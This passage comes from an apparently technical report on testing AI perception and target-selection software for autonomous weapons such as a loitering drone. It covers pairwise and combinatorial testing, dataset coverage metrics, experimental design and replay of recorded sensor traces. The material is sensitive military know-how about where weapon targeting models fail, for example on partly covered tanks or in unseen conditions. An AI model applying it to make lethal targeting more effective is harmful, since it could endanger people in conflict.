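| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

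No failure in the table needed more than six factors, and NIST says it has still not seen one that did. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason".

The table's results are much less encouraging for pairwise testing. Pairwise tests would have been enough to detect 97 per cent of the failures in medical devices, but only 53 per cent of those in the collision-avoidance software, where researchers had planted the errors. Results were also mixed for an early autonomous system, the expert system that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) reports that testing single values and pairs found 88 per cent of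 the bugs affecting the correctness and convergence of the system's plans, but only half of those in its interface with other software.

The data have weaknesses. The medical figures rest on 109 product recalls, because the other 233 reports were too vague to classify. Kuhn and Reilly, who read 194 bug reports for the browser and 171 for the server, warned that people may have found the easy bugs first. They also had trouble counting the conditions behind each bug, because a user might list six settings when only two mattered, while a single function named in a report might set several conditions at once. A later study, *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found that bugs which are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. "Never more than six" therefore describes the failures that people found and reported, and is not an established limit for all software.

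### Why a learned model may be different

The way people write programs may help explain the pattern. Faulty code often sits behind a condition such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", so a test with a pair of values that meets the condition will reach it. Kuhn and colleagues looked at 7,685 such conditions in airborne software and found that 74 per cent depended on one variable and 98 per cent on three or fewer. This can explain only part of the pattern, because most of the failures in their table needed more variables than the typical condition did.

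A neural network contains no written condition about fog or netting. Many networks have units that switch on and off, but each unit responds to a weighted sum of many inputs, so there is no obvious reason why a failure should depend on only two or three of the factors a tester happened to list.

In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues also cautioned that testing all combinations of a few factors is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if the variables take a small set of discrete values and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. The drone meets neither requirement. Distance and brightness vary continuously, and its tracker depends on the order in which frames arrive, which a list of static conditions leaves out.

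Testers may also leave out a factor that matters. Shaya's radar networks could identify many vehicles from the ground around them, so the type of soil evidently mattered. If soil is not on the testers' list, they might photograph every partly covered tank in the same muddy field. Their array would be complete, but they would still not know how the model handles a partly covered tank on sand.

#### Two experiments that point different ways

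Wan and Wang (2026) directly tested pairwise arrays on learned models in *M3-Test*. They studied four models that answer written questions about photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations of a damaged photograph with a damaged question on 1,500 questions.

They then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and under each kind of damage on its own. Two Qwen models got 26 and 29 per cent of these questions wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations, although they failed only about one combined test in 200.

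Pairwise arrays, which needed 25 runs each, found on average 51 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions, depending on the model. The same number of runs chosen at random found 40 to 46 per cent, and starting with the strongest damage found 61 to 68 per cent. For one Qwen model, the share found ranged from 41 to 61 per cent across 64 pairwise arrays, although each covered all the pairs. Wan and Wang conclude that covering pairs and finding failures are "distinct objectives".

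Past failures were a better guide. For three of the four models, starting with the combinations on which the other models had failed most often found 79 to 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions, about as many as starting with the model's own earlier failures. This suggests testing a weapon first in the configurations in which earlier versions failed. The exact percentages will not transfer, however, because blurred photographs and misspelt questions differ greatly from tanks under nets.

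In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) report more favourable evidence for testing small combinations. They altered properties such as brightness and scale in the inputs to five classification and detection tasks, some involving traffic signs and objects in driving scenes. Three kinds of alteration, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths, give 216 tests. They ran the 91 tests with at most two alterations and trained a second model on the results to predict accuracy in the 125 tests with all three.

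Predictions of accuracy under three alterations, based on accuracy under two, were generally within 7 percentage points when averaged over groups of tests. In the hardest group, where all three alterations were strong, the largest error was about 11 points. The predictions are useful if accuracy is easy to measure under two alterations but not under three.

The two results are compatible because average accuracy can fall quite smoothly as conditions get worse, even when the particular objects that a model gets wrong remain hard to predict. Arif and colleagues predicted averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs, whereas Wan and Wang tried to find individual questions that would fail. An operational tester needs to know both the average accuracy and which inputs will fail, and an 11-point error in the predicted average is already large for a weapon.

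### One pass is not an error rate

Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time it receives the same input, so one run can show whether a configuration works. But a configuration for the drone, such as "town, fog, night, partly hidden", describes countless different scenes. If the model fails in 30 per cent of them, a single test has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem. This also makes it unreliable to cross off combinations in step 6, because a combination that passed once may still have caused a failure in another test.

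If the drone passes all 16 runs of a pairwise array, assuming one that small exists, its average failure rate across those 16 configurations could still be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In any single configuration the rate could be as high as 95 per cent, because a model that fails that often would still pass one trial in 20.

Testers need 299 independent passes without an error to bound the failure rate in a configuration at 1 per cent, as calculated earlier. That comes to 4,784 passes for 16 configurations and about 4.65 million for all 15,552. At one pass every ten minutes, day and night, testing 16 configurations would take about a month and testing all of them would take 88 years.

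Nearly every good model would fail even the smaller programme, since a model that fails once in 1,000 passes has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 4,784 without an error. A weaker requirement, bounding the failure rate at 10 per cent in each of 16 configurations, needs only 464 error-free passes in total.

With a fixed number of passes, testers must choose between covering more configurations and measuring fewer of them well. If they make one pass in each of 480 configurations, they have a good chance of finding a combination that nearly always fails, so this plan suits a search for weaknesses. If they instead make 30 passes in each of 16 configurations, they learn more about those 16 but nothing about most of the others. That plan is better for supporting a claim about performance in conditions the commander has specified.

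*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations to help estimate how much risk remains. A high share is a good warning because nobody has shown that the system works in those combinations, but even a share of zero does not measure how often the model fails.

### What design of experiments adds

Testers who want to measure performance as well as search for failures can use the design of experiments, a branch of statistics. NIST (2016) describes combinatorial testing as an extension of it, but the two have different aims. A covering array ensures that each combination occurs at least once. A designed experiment chooses and repeats configurations so that a statistician can estimate how much each factor changes the result (its effect) and whether the effect of one factor depends on another (an interaction).

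The four runs in the small case happen to serve both purposes, because every pair occurs equally often. Suppose testers fly many passes in each, and the drone's true recall in all eight configurations is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Background and light | Exposed | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Open, day | 96% (run 1) | 88% |
| Open, night | 92% | 84% (run 2) |
| Built-up, day | 92% | 84% (run 3) |
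| Built-up, night | 88% (run 4) | 40% |

In the four tested configurations, recall averages 92 per cent for exposed tanks and 84 per cent for partly covered ones, so partial cover lowers recall by an estimated 8 percentage points. Night and a built-up background each lower it by an estimated 4 points. If these effects add up, recall for a partly covered tank in a built-up area at night should be 96 − 8 − 4 − 4 = 80 per cent, but it is actually 40 per cent.

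The statistician cannot detect this from the four runs. Estimating the baseline and three effects uses all four results, which leaves none to check whether the effects add up. Running all eight configurations would show that night lowers performance by 4 points everywhere except for covered tanks in built-up areas, where the drop is 44 points.

Estimating interactions takes far more configurations than covering them. In the eight-factor example, a 16-run pairwise array would be too small to estimate even a baseline and a separate effect for every level, which add up to 20 quantities. Including all two-factor interactions brings the total to 177, and the experiment needs at least that many different configurations. Statisticians usually reduce the number by assuming that most interactions are negligible, or that performance changes smoothly with distance and angle. The Pentagon's developmental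 testers warn that learned models may not behave so smoothly.

A designed experiment makes better use of each pass than a covering array does. Suppose testers fly 100 passes in each of 16 configurations, and recall is about 90 per cent. They can estimate recall in one configuration to within about 6 percentage points. If the design is balanced, each type of background appears in four configurations, so the testers can pool 400 passes to estimate average recall against that background to within about 3 points. A covering array does not have to be balanced. One type of background might appear in seven configurations, mostly in clear weather, and another in only four, so a difference in average recall between them could be due to weather rather than background.

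## Does covering combinations predict how a perception model performs?

Testers can use combinations of conditions to plan trials, but they can also count the combinations that appear in existing images. The Pentagon's manual suggests such a measure as one way to judge a test dataset. If the missing combinations showed where a model was likely to fail, testers could find its weaknesses before flying any trials. Researchers at Virginia Tech, NIST and elsewhere have studied this since about 2020, partly with money from the Pentagon's operational test office.

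### Measuring coverage

Testers first tag every image with one level of each factor, such as "town", "night" and "partly covered". They sort continuous values such as brightness into bins. They then list every n-way combination that occurs in at least one image and divide by the number that are possible:

combinatorial coverage = combinations present / combinations possible

The correct label can also be a factor. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a model meant to distinguish huskies from wolves that had instead learned to detect snow. Its training images lacked combinations such as huskies in snow and wolves in towns. A list of missing pairs would have revealed this before training, provided someone had recorded which images contained snow.

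Many possible combinations will not matter for a particular mission. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore defined a measure that compares two datasets. The source dataset is usually the training data, and the target dataset comes from the place where the model will be used:

set difference combinatorial coverage = combinations in the target but not in the source / combinations in the target

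The name is confusing because a high value means the source covers the target poorly. At 0, the source contains every combination in the target, and at 1 it contains none.

Here is a toy example with seven images of tanks:

| Dataset | Background | Light | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Open | Day | Exposed |
| Source | Open | Night | Exposed |
| Source | Open | Day | Partly covered |
| Source | Built-up | Day | Exposed |
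| Target | Built-up | Day | Exposed |
| Target | Built-up | Night | Exposed |
| Target | Built-up | Day | Partly covered |

Twelve pairs of levels are possible. The source contains nine (75 per cent) and the target seven (58 per cent). Two of the target's seven pairs, built-up with night and built-up with partly covered, are missing from the source, so the set difference is 2/7, or 29 per cent.

In the other direction the figure is 4/9 (44 per cent), because the target contains none of the source's four pairs that involve open ground. That gap should matter less for a model trained on the source, because it only means that the training data includes some conditions absent from the target.

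Coverage counts every missing pair equally, however important it is. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) uses a dataset of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) with tags for hair, live birth and habitat. The dataset contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs. The missing pairs are hair without live birth, which covers little more than platypuses and echidnas, and an ocean habitat without live birth, which covers most fish.

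### Aircraft in California

In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues tried the measure on 32,000 satellite images, each only 20 by 20 pixels, a quarter of which show an aircraft. They trained a network to recognise which images show an aircraft, using 21,151 from southern California, and tested it on 10,849 from northern California. Accuracy was 98 per cent on the southern images and 92.19 per cent on the northern ones. There was no such drop when they trained on northern images and tested on southern ones.

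The images came with no metadata except their general location, so the researchers calculated twelve features from the pixels, the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each feature's range into three bins of equal width, then counted pairs of a feature bin and a label ("plane" or "no plane"). That gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

| | South | North |
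|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs present, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other dataset | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The southern dataset had twice as many images but covered fewer pairs. The set difference also matched the change in accuracy, since the north contained more pairs that were new to a southern model than the south contained for a northern one. According to *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020), all eight pairs found only in the north involve aircraft. Four are aircraft in dark images, and four are aircraft in images where a colour value or the brightness varies a lot.

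This is weak evidence, however, because with only one pair of datasets, even a meaningless measure would have had an even chance of predicting the right direction.

The missing pairs also explain few of the errors. The network got about 850 northern images wrong, some 630 more than it would have at 98 per cent accuracy. Fewer than 100 northern images contained any of these pairs, so even if the network had failed on all of them, they would account for less than a sixth of the extra errors. The missing pairs may reflect some broader difference between north and south.

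The result may also depend on how the researchers chose the bins. With bins of equal width, one bin can end up with nearly all the images. The 2020 slides show six example images, and all 36 of their variance values are in the lowest bin. If the researchers had instead put a third of the images in each bin, both datasets might well have contained all 72 pairs, which would have made the set difference zero in both directions.

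#### Adding the missing images

Ahamed and colleagues then added some northern images to the training data. They chose images with combinations of three to five tags that the southern data lacked, and compared the results with adding the same number of images at random. Each figure is the average of three training runs:

| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen by coverage | Accuracy, chosen at random |
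|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

Adding 395 images chosen by coverage worked better than adding 879 chosen at random. But the researchers tested each model on the remaining northern images, so choosing by coverage also removed the unfamiliar images from the test. With 395 images added, the easier test could explain the whole advantage if the models trained on random additions got slightly under half of the unfamiliar images wrong. The researchers acknowledged this problem and suggested measuring accuracy separately on images with and without missing combinations.

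### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, made that comparison with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six angles. They used four factors:

- the digit itself;
- whether it contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do;
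- how much of the image is ink, in four bins with equal numbers of images;
- which of 25 regions the image falls into on a map made by an autoencoder, a second network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

Each image therefore contains six pairs. The researchers counted an image as covered if all six also occurred among the upright digits.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Rotated pairs absent from upright data | Upright pairs absent from rotated data | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
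|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images that contained a new pair. This is good evidence that testers can use coverage to build a harder test set, even without access to the model's internals.

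Coverage was much less useful for predicting accuracy at a new angle. The measure that matched the drop in California, the share of pairs in the test images that were absent from the training images, was 7 per cent at both 15 and 75 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95 to 20 per cent. Anyone who had chosen that measure in advance would have had little warning of the failure. The correlation Cody and colleagues report uses the reverse measure, the share of pairs in the training images that were absent from the test images.

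Most errors also occurred on covered images. At 30 degrees, the network got about 2,310 covered images and about 180 uncovered ones wrong, so 93 per cent of its errors were on images with no missing pair. At 45 degrees, about 75 per cent of its errors were on such images.

The correlation also depended on including the autoencoder's map as a factor. Without it, the researchers found no relationship between coverage and error, because rotating a digit hardly changes the other factors. They added the map because they knew the images would be rotated and wanted a factor that rotation would change. Weapon testers often won't know which change to prepare for.

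#### Training sets chosen for coverage

Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one with 9,000 digits at 15 degrees and the other with 4,000 at each of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both networks got 99 per cent of new digits right at 15 degrees. When tested on 30, 45 and 60 degrees together, the first got about 73 per cent right and the second about 85 per cent.

The researchers credit the second set's better coverage, but it also had a third more images, and some were at one of the test angles. Since the study had only 10,000 images at each angle and tested on all of them, the second network apparently trained on 4,000 of its test images. The set differences were almost the same for both training sets, at 7.8 and 7.0 per cent.

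Retraining the upright network on uncovered images alone did not improve its accuracy at the new angles, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. Accuracy improved when the researchers added images from the same regions of the map as the uncovered ones. In California, images with missing combinations had seemed to help, so it is unclear whether a developer should collect exactly the missing combinations or a broader sample around them.

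### Further tests of the link

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) used six tabular datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They split each test set into records a classifier got right and records it got wrong, then measured the share of the training data's combinations that were missing from each group. The two groups' shares differed in every case except one, and the researchers took this as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

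The size of the groups could produce the same pattern. If a classifier gets 90 out of 100 records right, those 90 will usually contain more combinations than the other 10, even if the errors are random. The one exception to the pattern was a classifier with 48 per cent accuracy, whose two groups were about equal in size. The difference between the groups also tended to grow with accuracy, as it would if size were the cause. Cody and Freeman note that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset.

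Other researchers measure coverage inside the network by recording which of its units a test set activates. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports no significant correlation, in preliminary experiments, between such measures and a model's performance or its resistance to attack. A test set could activate nearly every unit because it shares the training set's biases. Cody and colleagues reply that their measure compares two sets of natural images rather than counting every theoretically possible activation. That answers the criticism of measures inside the network, but covering inputs doesn't guarantee that testers find failures either. Wan and Wang judged their sets of tests by the failures those tests exposed rather than by input coverage alone.

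An experiment on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft, comes closer to a weapon's task. Lanus, Freeman and their colleagues built one test set that contained every combination. They then trained a series of models from scratch, each on the same amount of data but with a different combination left out. If a model did worse on images with the combination missing from its training data, the omission was probably the cause.

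Image resolution, biome (the type of natural environment) and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall. The satellite's steepest sideways viewing angle had no significant effect on either, although a change of viewing angle made the radar networks that Shaya and Pulella tested perform much worse. Testers therefore can't assume that the factors that matter for one sensor will matter for another. They could use the method to find out which factors matter for their own model, but they would need the training data and enough computing time to train many models.

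### How often a combination occurs

Ordinary coverage measures only whether a combination occurs. Suppose just one of the 10,000 images in a training set shows a partly hidden tank at night. That combination counts as covered, but the model will probably learn little from one image. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) supports this with experiments in which models were more likely to learn a feature the more often it appeared in the data.

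Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed ways to measure the frequency of each combination in training data. In a pilot study, they tested how an uneven distribution, or skew, affects performance, using one open-source dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms. They made three observations:

- performance can rise or fall as the data become more skewed;
- standard methods for ranking the importance of features do not predict the effect of skew;
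- adding more data may not remove the effect.

Skew sometimes helps, perhaps because it gives a model more examples of a difficult combination, so a perfectly even dataset is not always the best one. The study was too small to establish how large these effects would be for a tank detector.

An older database study, *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018), found more benefit from additional data. Its classifier, trained on criminal records, did acceptably on a random test set but could do badly on minority groups with few records. Adding data to fill the gaps improved the results for those groups. The two findings need not conflict, because extra data with the same proportions as the original leaves the skew in place.

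A single test image of a combination, like a single trial, provides little information about the error rate, so a useful coverage report would give the number of independent scenes for each combination.

### What the tags leave out

Whoever chooses the factors and bins has a lot of control over the coverage figure. Suppose testers divide distance into two bands and viewing angle into two ranges, and the dataset includes all four combinations. If they instead divided distance into ten bands and angle into nine, there would be 90 combinations, and the same images might include only 50. A programme that had to reach 90 per cent coverage could do so by merging bins, without collecting another image. To prevent this, testers could fix the factors and bins before they see the data, and ask people who know the terrain and the enemy to review them.

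Images with identical tags can also be very different inputs to a model. The California study's features are averages and variances over a whole image, so shuffling an image's 400 pixels could make the aircraft disappear without changing any of the twelve values. The tag "partly covered" has a similar problem, because a wall might hide a tank's tracks in one image and its turret in another.

An image used to test an object detector may contain several objects. If testers tag whole images, a picture of an exposed tank beside a partly covered truck will seem to contain the pair "tank, partly covered". Testers therefore need to tag each object separately, which takes more work.

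Software can look for gaps without tags by flagging images that have too few similar images in the dataset. DataEval's *Coverage* documentation page gives the example of a dataset with many images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches, a shortage that an ordinary metadata check would probably miss. The results depend on how the software measures similarity. When Rainey and colleagues used a distance measure to flag unfamiliar radar images, their networks classified most of the flagged images correctly. The software also cannot flag a kind of image that the dataset lacks entirely.

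These experiments also differ greatly from battlefield conditions. The digit and California images are tiny, and none of the studies included an opponent trying to exploit the gaps.

### Finding gaps or certifying performance

Proponents can reply that coverage is meant to find gaps, not to certify performance. Lanus and Freeman mostly describe it this way, and they warn that including unimportant features or omitting important ones can make the results misleading. On this view, a missing combination gives testers a reason to collect images or run trials that include it, but a high coverage percentage proves nothing about the model's accuracy.

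The experiments support this narrower claim reasonably well. Uncovered digits were harder at every angle, and leaving certain combinations out of the RarePlanes training data measurably reduced performance. Looking for gaps takes little effort once the tags exist, but not every gap matters, so testers still need to judge which ones to fill first.

The 2024 slides go further, suggesting that a hypothetical organisation with a model trained in a desert and a coming mission in the Arctic use the model if coverage is sufficient. The digit experiment clearly shows the risk of doing this. At 30 degrees, the network was right on only 76 per cent of the covered images, compared with 99 per cent of upright ones. Before relying on the desert model in the Arctic, testers would have to measure its accuracy on Arctic images, including those whose combinations all occur in the training data.

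## What can replaying captured sensor recordings test?

Most of the test data described so far consists of separate images, which lack the frame order and timing that a drone's tracker depends on. Testers can keep both by recording everything the sensors produce on a flight, called a captured trace, and later feeding it to the software as if the flight were happening again, called replay. Suppliers of test equipment also use the terms data reprocessing, playback and re-simulation, according to the *data replay* product page of dSPACE, one such supplier.

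### What a trace has to contain

A video file is not enough. For the example drone, a useful trace would hold the following:

| Content | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor frames | A trace that holds only the old detector's boxes cannot test a new detector |
| Time stamps | The tracker calculates speeds from the intervals between frames |
| The drone's position, speed and orientation | The software uses them to turn a place in the image into a place on the ground |
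| Calibration | Lens distortion and the camera's mounting angle shift every object |
| Messages | The software needs the operator's commands and the limits of the marked area |
| Ground truth | Without the right answers, testers can only compare versions with each other |

Small timing errors can spoil a trace. Suppose the camera is turning at 20 degrees per second, and its time stamps are a tenth of a second behind the orientation data. The software will then calculate a direction two degrees off, which shifts the calculated position of an object two kilometres away by about 70 metres. Near the edge of the marked area, that could make a correct target selection look wrong.

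Raw frames also take up a lot of space. An infrared camera recording 640 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 71 gigabytes an hour. Compression saves space but may remove the faint detail that distinguishes a distant tank from a warm rock.

On a test range, testers can get much of the ground truth by putting satellite-navigation recorders in the target vehicles and calculating where each vehicle should appear in every frame. They still have to note by hand whether a vehicle had its engine running or a net over it.

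Military research groups have not always kept such records well. The US Naval Postgraduate School's *Data Strategy for Autonomous Systems* calls data collection in robot experiments "haphazard and incomplete". The school has been working on standard descriptions of data formats so that people can archive and play back mission orders, telemetry and sensor streams. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that vendors may refuse to share key data they consider proprietary, or may use their own labels and formats. A government team could then need the contractor's software to read its own recordings.

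### Recording without a launch

Testers can fly a reusable drone past the same tank a hundred times, but a missile destroys itself on its first flight, so recordings of real launches are expensive. In captive-carry testing, an aircraft carries the missile, or just its seeker (the sensor and processor in its nose), towards the targets without releasing it. The seeker searches and tracks as it would in an attack while a recorder stores its data, then the aircraft turns away and repeats the pass.

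Suppose the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second, starts recording five kilometres from a tank and turns away at one kilometre. Each pass lasts 40 seconds and produces 1,200 frames, but counts as only one trial. The recording omits the last kilometre, where the weapon would have its last chance to detect a mistake and break off. The tank's width in the image would also grow tenfold between 1,000 and 100 metres. The aircraft vibrates differently from the missile and may approach at a different angle. Captive carry therefore provides better evidence about finding and tracking targets at a distance than about the end of an attack.

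The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook recommends a broader version of this idea, in which testers run the autonomy software on a surrogate platform before putting it on the real one. Its examples range from a foam hobby aircraft to the QF-16, a fighter converted to fly without a pilot. The guidebook cautions that a surrogate may differ too much from the final platform for the results to apply generally.

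### How a replay runs

1. Testers choose the traces and fix the version and settings of the software.
2. They start the component and bring it to the right state. According to NI's *Replay and HIL AD Reference Architecture Theory of Operation*, a guide from a maker of test equipment, a device may need a start-up sequence before it accepts sensor data, and regular messages to keep it running. The replay system has to imitate these. Testers should also start a few seconds early, so that the tracker has built up the same history as in flight.
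3. The replay system feeds in frames, positions and messages, aligned by their time stamps.
4. It logs the output of every stage, including boxes, scores, tracks and the selected target, along with how long each stage took.
5. Testers compare the log with the ground truth, or with the log of an earlier version.

The software can run on ordinary computers or on the drone's own processor. *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the car-testing standards body ASAM, favors the real hardware late in development but ordinary computers early on, because testers can run many replays on them in parallel. Both set-ups let testers insert faults into the recorded data, for instance by deleting every tenth frame or delaying the position messages by half a second.

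The same software can give different results on the same recording, because programs that run in parallel do not always handle messages in the same order. *Simulate, Validate, Repeat* describes a replay system for vehicles that enforces a fixed message order and runs on a virtual clock, which can go faster or slower than real time. Even with such a system, it would be sensible to replay one version twice before comparing it with another, because any difference between those two replays comes from the test set-up.

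### Comparing versions and tracing failures

Like a fixed set of images, replay gives two versions of a model identical inputs, which makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 200 recorded passes and the new one on 12. If testers had flown 200 different passes for each version, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about 14 per cent of the time. With replay, testers can see that the new version corrected nine failures and introduced one. Equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. Testers can also examine the new failure to find out what went wrong.

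Once the recordings exist, replaying them takes much less time than flying more passes. Flying 200 passes at ten minutes each takes 33 hours. Replaying 40 seconds from each pass takes a little over two hours on one computer, or 13 minutes on ten.

This makes replay well suited to regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook warns that AI systems change so quickly that testers struggle to generalise from any one test. With replay, they can at least repeat the same test after every change. The autonomy guidebook advises testers to keep failure cases in the regression set and automate them where possible. For the drone, that would mean adding every trace on which an earlier version failed, though those traces would then no longer be independent test data.

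Testers can also use replay to find the cause of a failure. Suppose the drone dived at a tractor during a trial. Testers can replay the recording but give the tracker the correct boxes and labels instead of the model's. If the software no longer selects the tractor, the error came from detection or classification. If it still does, the error came from tracking or target selection.

Replay depends on detailed logs from inside the system. The autonomy guidebook calls collecting these logs "cognitive instrumentation" and describes it as a way to distinguish coding errors from insufficient training data or a faulty sensor. The logging adds engineering work and can produce more data than testers can easily analyse. If the failure does not recur in replay, the cause may be something that was not recorded, such as an overheated processor.

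### Why replay suits perception better than targeting

Replay is an open-loop test, which means the system's outputs do not change its later inputs. In NI's example, a device commands a vehicle to turn, but the camera data continue to show the original path.

A fixed recording is usually adequate for testing a detector. Whether a frame contains a tank does not depend on what the drone does next, so every frame has a right answer. The exception is when the tracker controls where the camera points. If a new tracker would have turned the camera to the left, the recording does not contain the image it would have received.

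Target selection is harder to test this way. Testers can stop the recording at any moment and check which track the software would choose. But if the recorded drone turned towards one vehicle and the new version would have turned towards another, the remaining frames do not show what the new version would have seen. The new version might, for example, have circled a wall and found that the "tank" behind it was a tractor. A recording made from the other side of the wall will not show this, so testers cannot credit the software for a sensible decision to look again.

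The enemy cannot respond either. If a tank crew heard the drone during the recording and drove into the trees, they will do so in every replay, even if the new version would have flown too far away to be heard.

There may also be no agreed answer to compare a choice with. The autonomy guidebook lists complex scenarios without an established correct solution among the problems of analysing test data. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that in research on cars, open-loop evaluation works only for models trained to imitate a driver, because the driver's recorded actions can serve as the right answers. Researchers do not use it for models trained by reinforcement learning. Some weapons may use such models to choose targets.

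dSPACE claims that replay is as realistic as a real test drive because it uses real data. That is fair for the individual frames, but it holds for the whole run only while the tested software does what the recorded vehicle did.

#### How long a recording stays relevant

Suppose that at every step a controller has a small, independent chance of doing something that takes the drone off the recorded path. If the chance is 1 per cent, the probability that it is still on the path after n steps is 0.99ⁿ:

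| Steps | 1% chance per step | 0.1% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

In replay, every step starts from the recorded position, so the first controller would agree with the recording 99 per cent of the time however long the trace was. In flight, it would probably leave the path before step 100. It would reach that step in just over three seconds if it decided on every frame at 30 frames a second, or in a minute and 40 seconds if it decided once a second.

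A new version may leave the recorded path because it has found a better route, so a departure is not necessarily a failure. The calculation shows how soon the recording stops describing the flight. It is a simplification, because real departures tend to cluster at difficult moments.

### Evidence from self-driving cars

Researchers have measured how well self-driving cars' open-loop scores predict their performance in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions affect what happens next. This evidence applies to weapons by analogy, because a car follows a road among drivers who mostly want to avoid a collision, and these studies test steering and planning more than recognition.

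*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, an early study by Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), found that two models with identical errors on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. The 2020 survey reports that, across 45 models, mean squared error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of successful drives, while the correlations for three other error measures each exceeded 0.6. Squaring these correlations shows that mean squared error accounts for 15 per cent of the variation in success, and each of the other measures for at least 36 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues also found that errors predicted driving performance much better when the validation data were suitably chosen, so a weak correlation may partly reflect a poor choice of recordings.

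Later results cast more doubt on measures that compare a planned path with the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Dauner and colleagues reported that the method that ranked first in open-loop tests in a 2023 competition did badly in closed-loop ones. A year later, Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best open-loop scores on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other traffic. A car usually keeps moving much as it was, so the network could predict the recorded path well without recognising anything.

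Wang and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch then tested whether a better open-loop score would help. They compared published results for the same driving systems on different benchmarks, without running new trials. The open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, checks the path a system plans for the next four seconds against the recorded movements of other traffic. It deducts points for collisions and leaving the road, and rewards progress. The closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, has each system drive 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react.

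| Open-loop measure | Systems compared | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM total score | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM: progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM: staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| NAVSIM: time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| NAVSIM: avoiding collisions at fault | 8 | 0.45 |

A shorter distance from the recorded path is better, so a perfect predictor in the first row would have a correlation of −1. With seven systems, −0.36 is too weak to distinguish from chance. It may also be wrong, because the results Wang and colleagues list for those systems give −0.14.

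The 0.90 correlation is much more encouraging, but with only eight systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The figure for collisions is low partly because the systems had similar scores, all between 97.8 and 99.5. The closed-loop benchmark is itself a simulation, and a system's score on it can rise or fall by about five points from one run to the next.

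The SafeDrive system had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked fifth of eight in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they say elsewhere that the version of Bench2Drive used for these results leaves slow driving out of the main score and relaxes the time limit.

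Their more general point is plausible. A system that drives slightly too slowly loses little over four seconds, but over a whole route it may miss a green light and fall further behind. Replay could similarly make a cautious weapon look better than it is. Suppose a new version of the drone's software waits two seconds longer before it selects a target. It makes fewer wrong selections in replay, but in flight it might overshoot and have to circle back, giving the tank time to reach cover.

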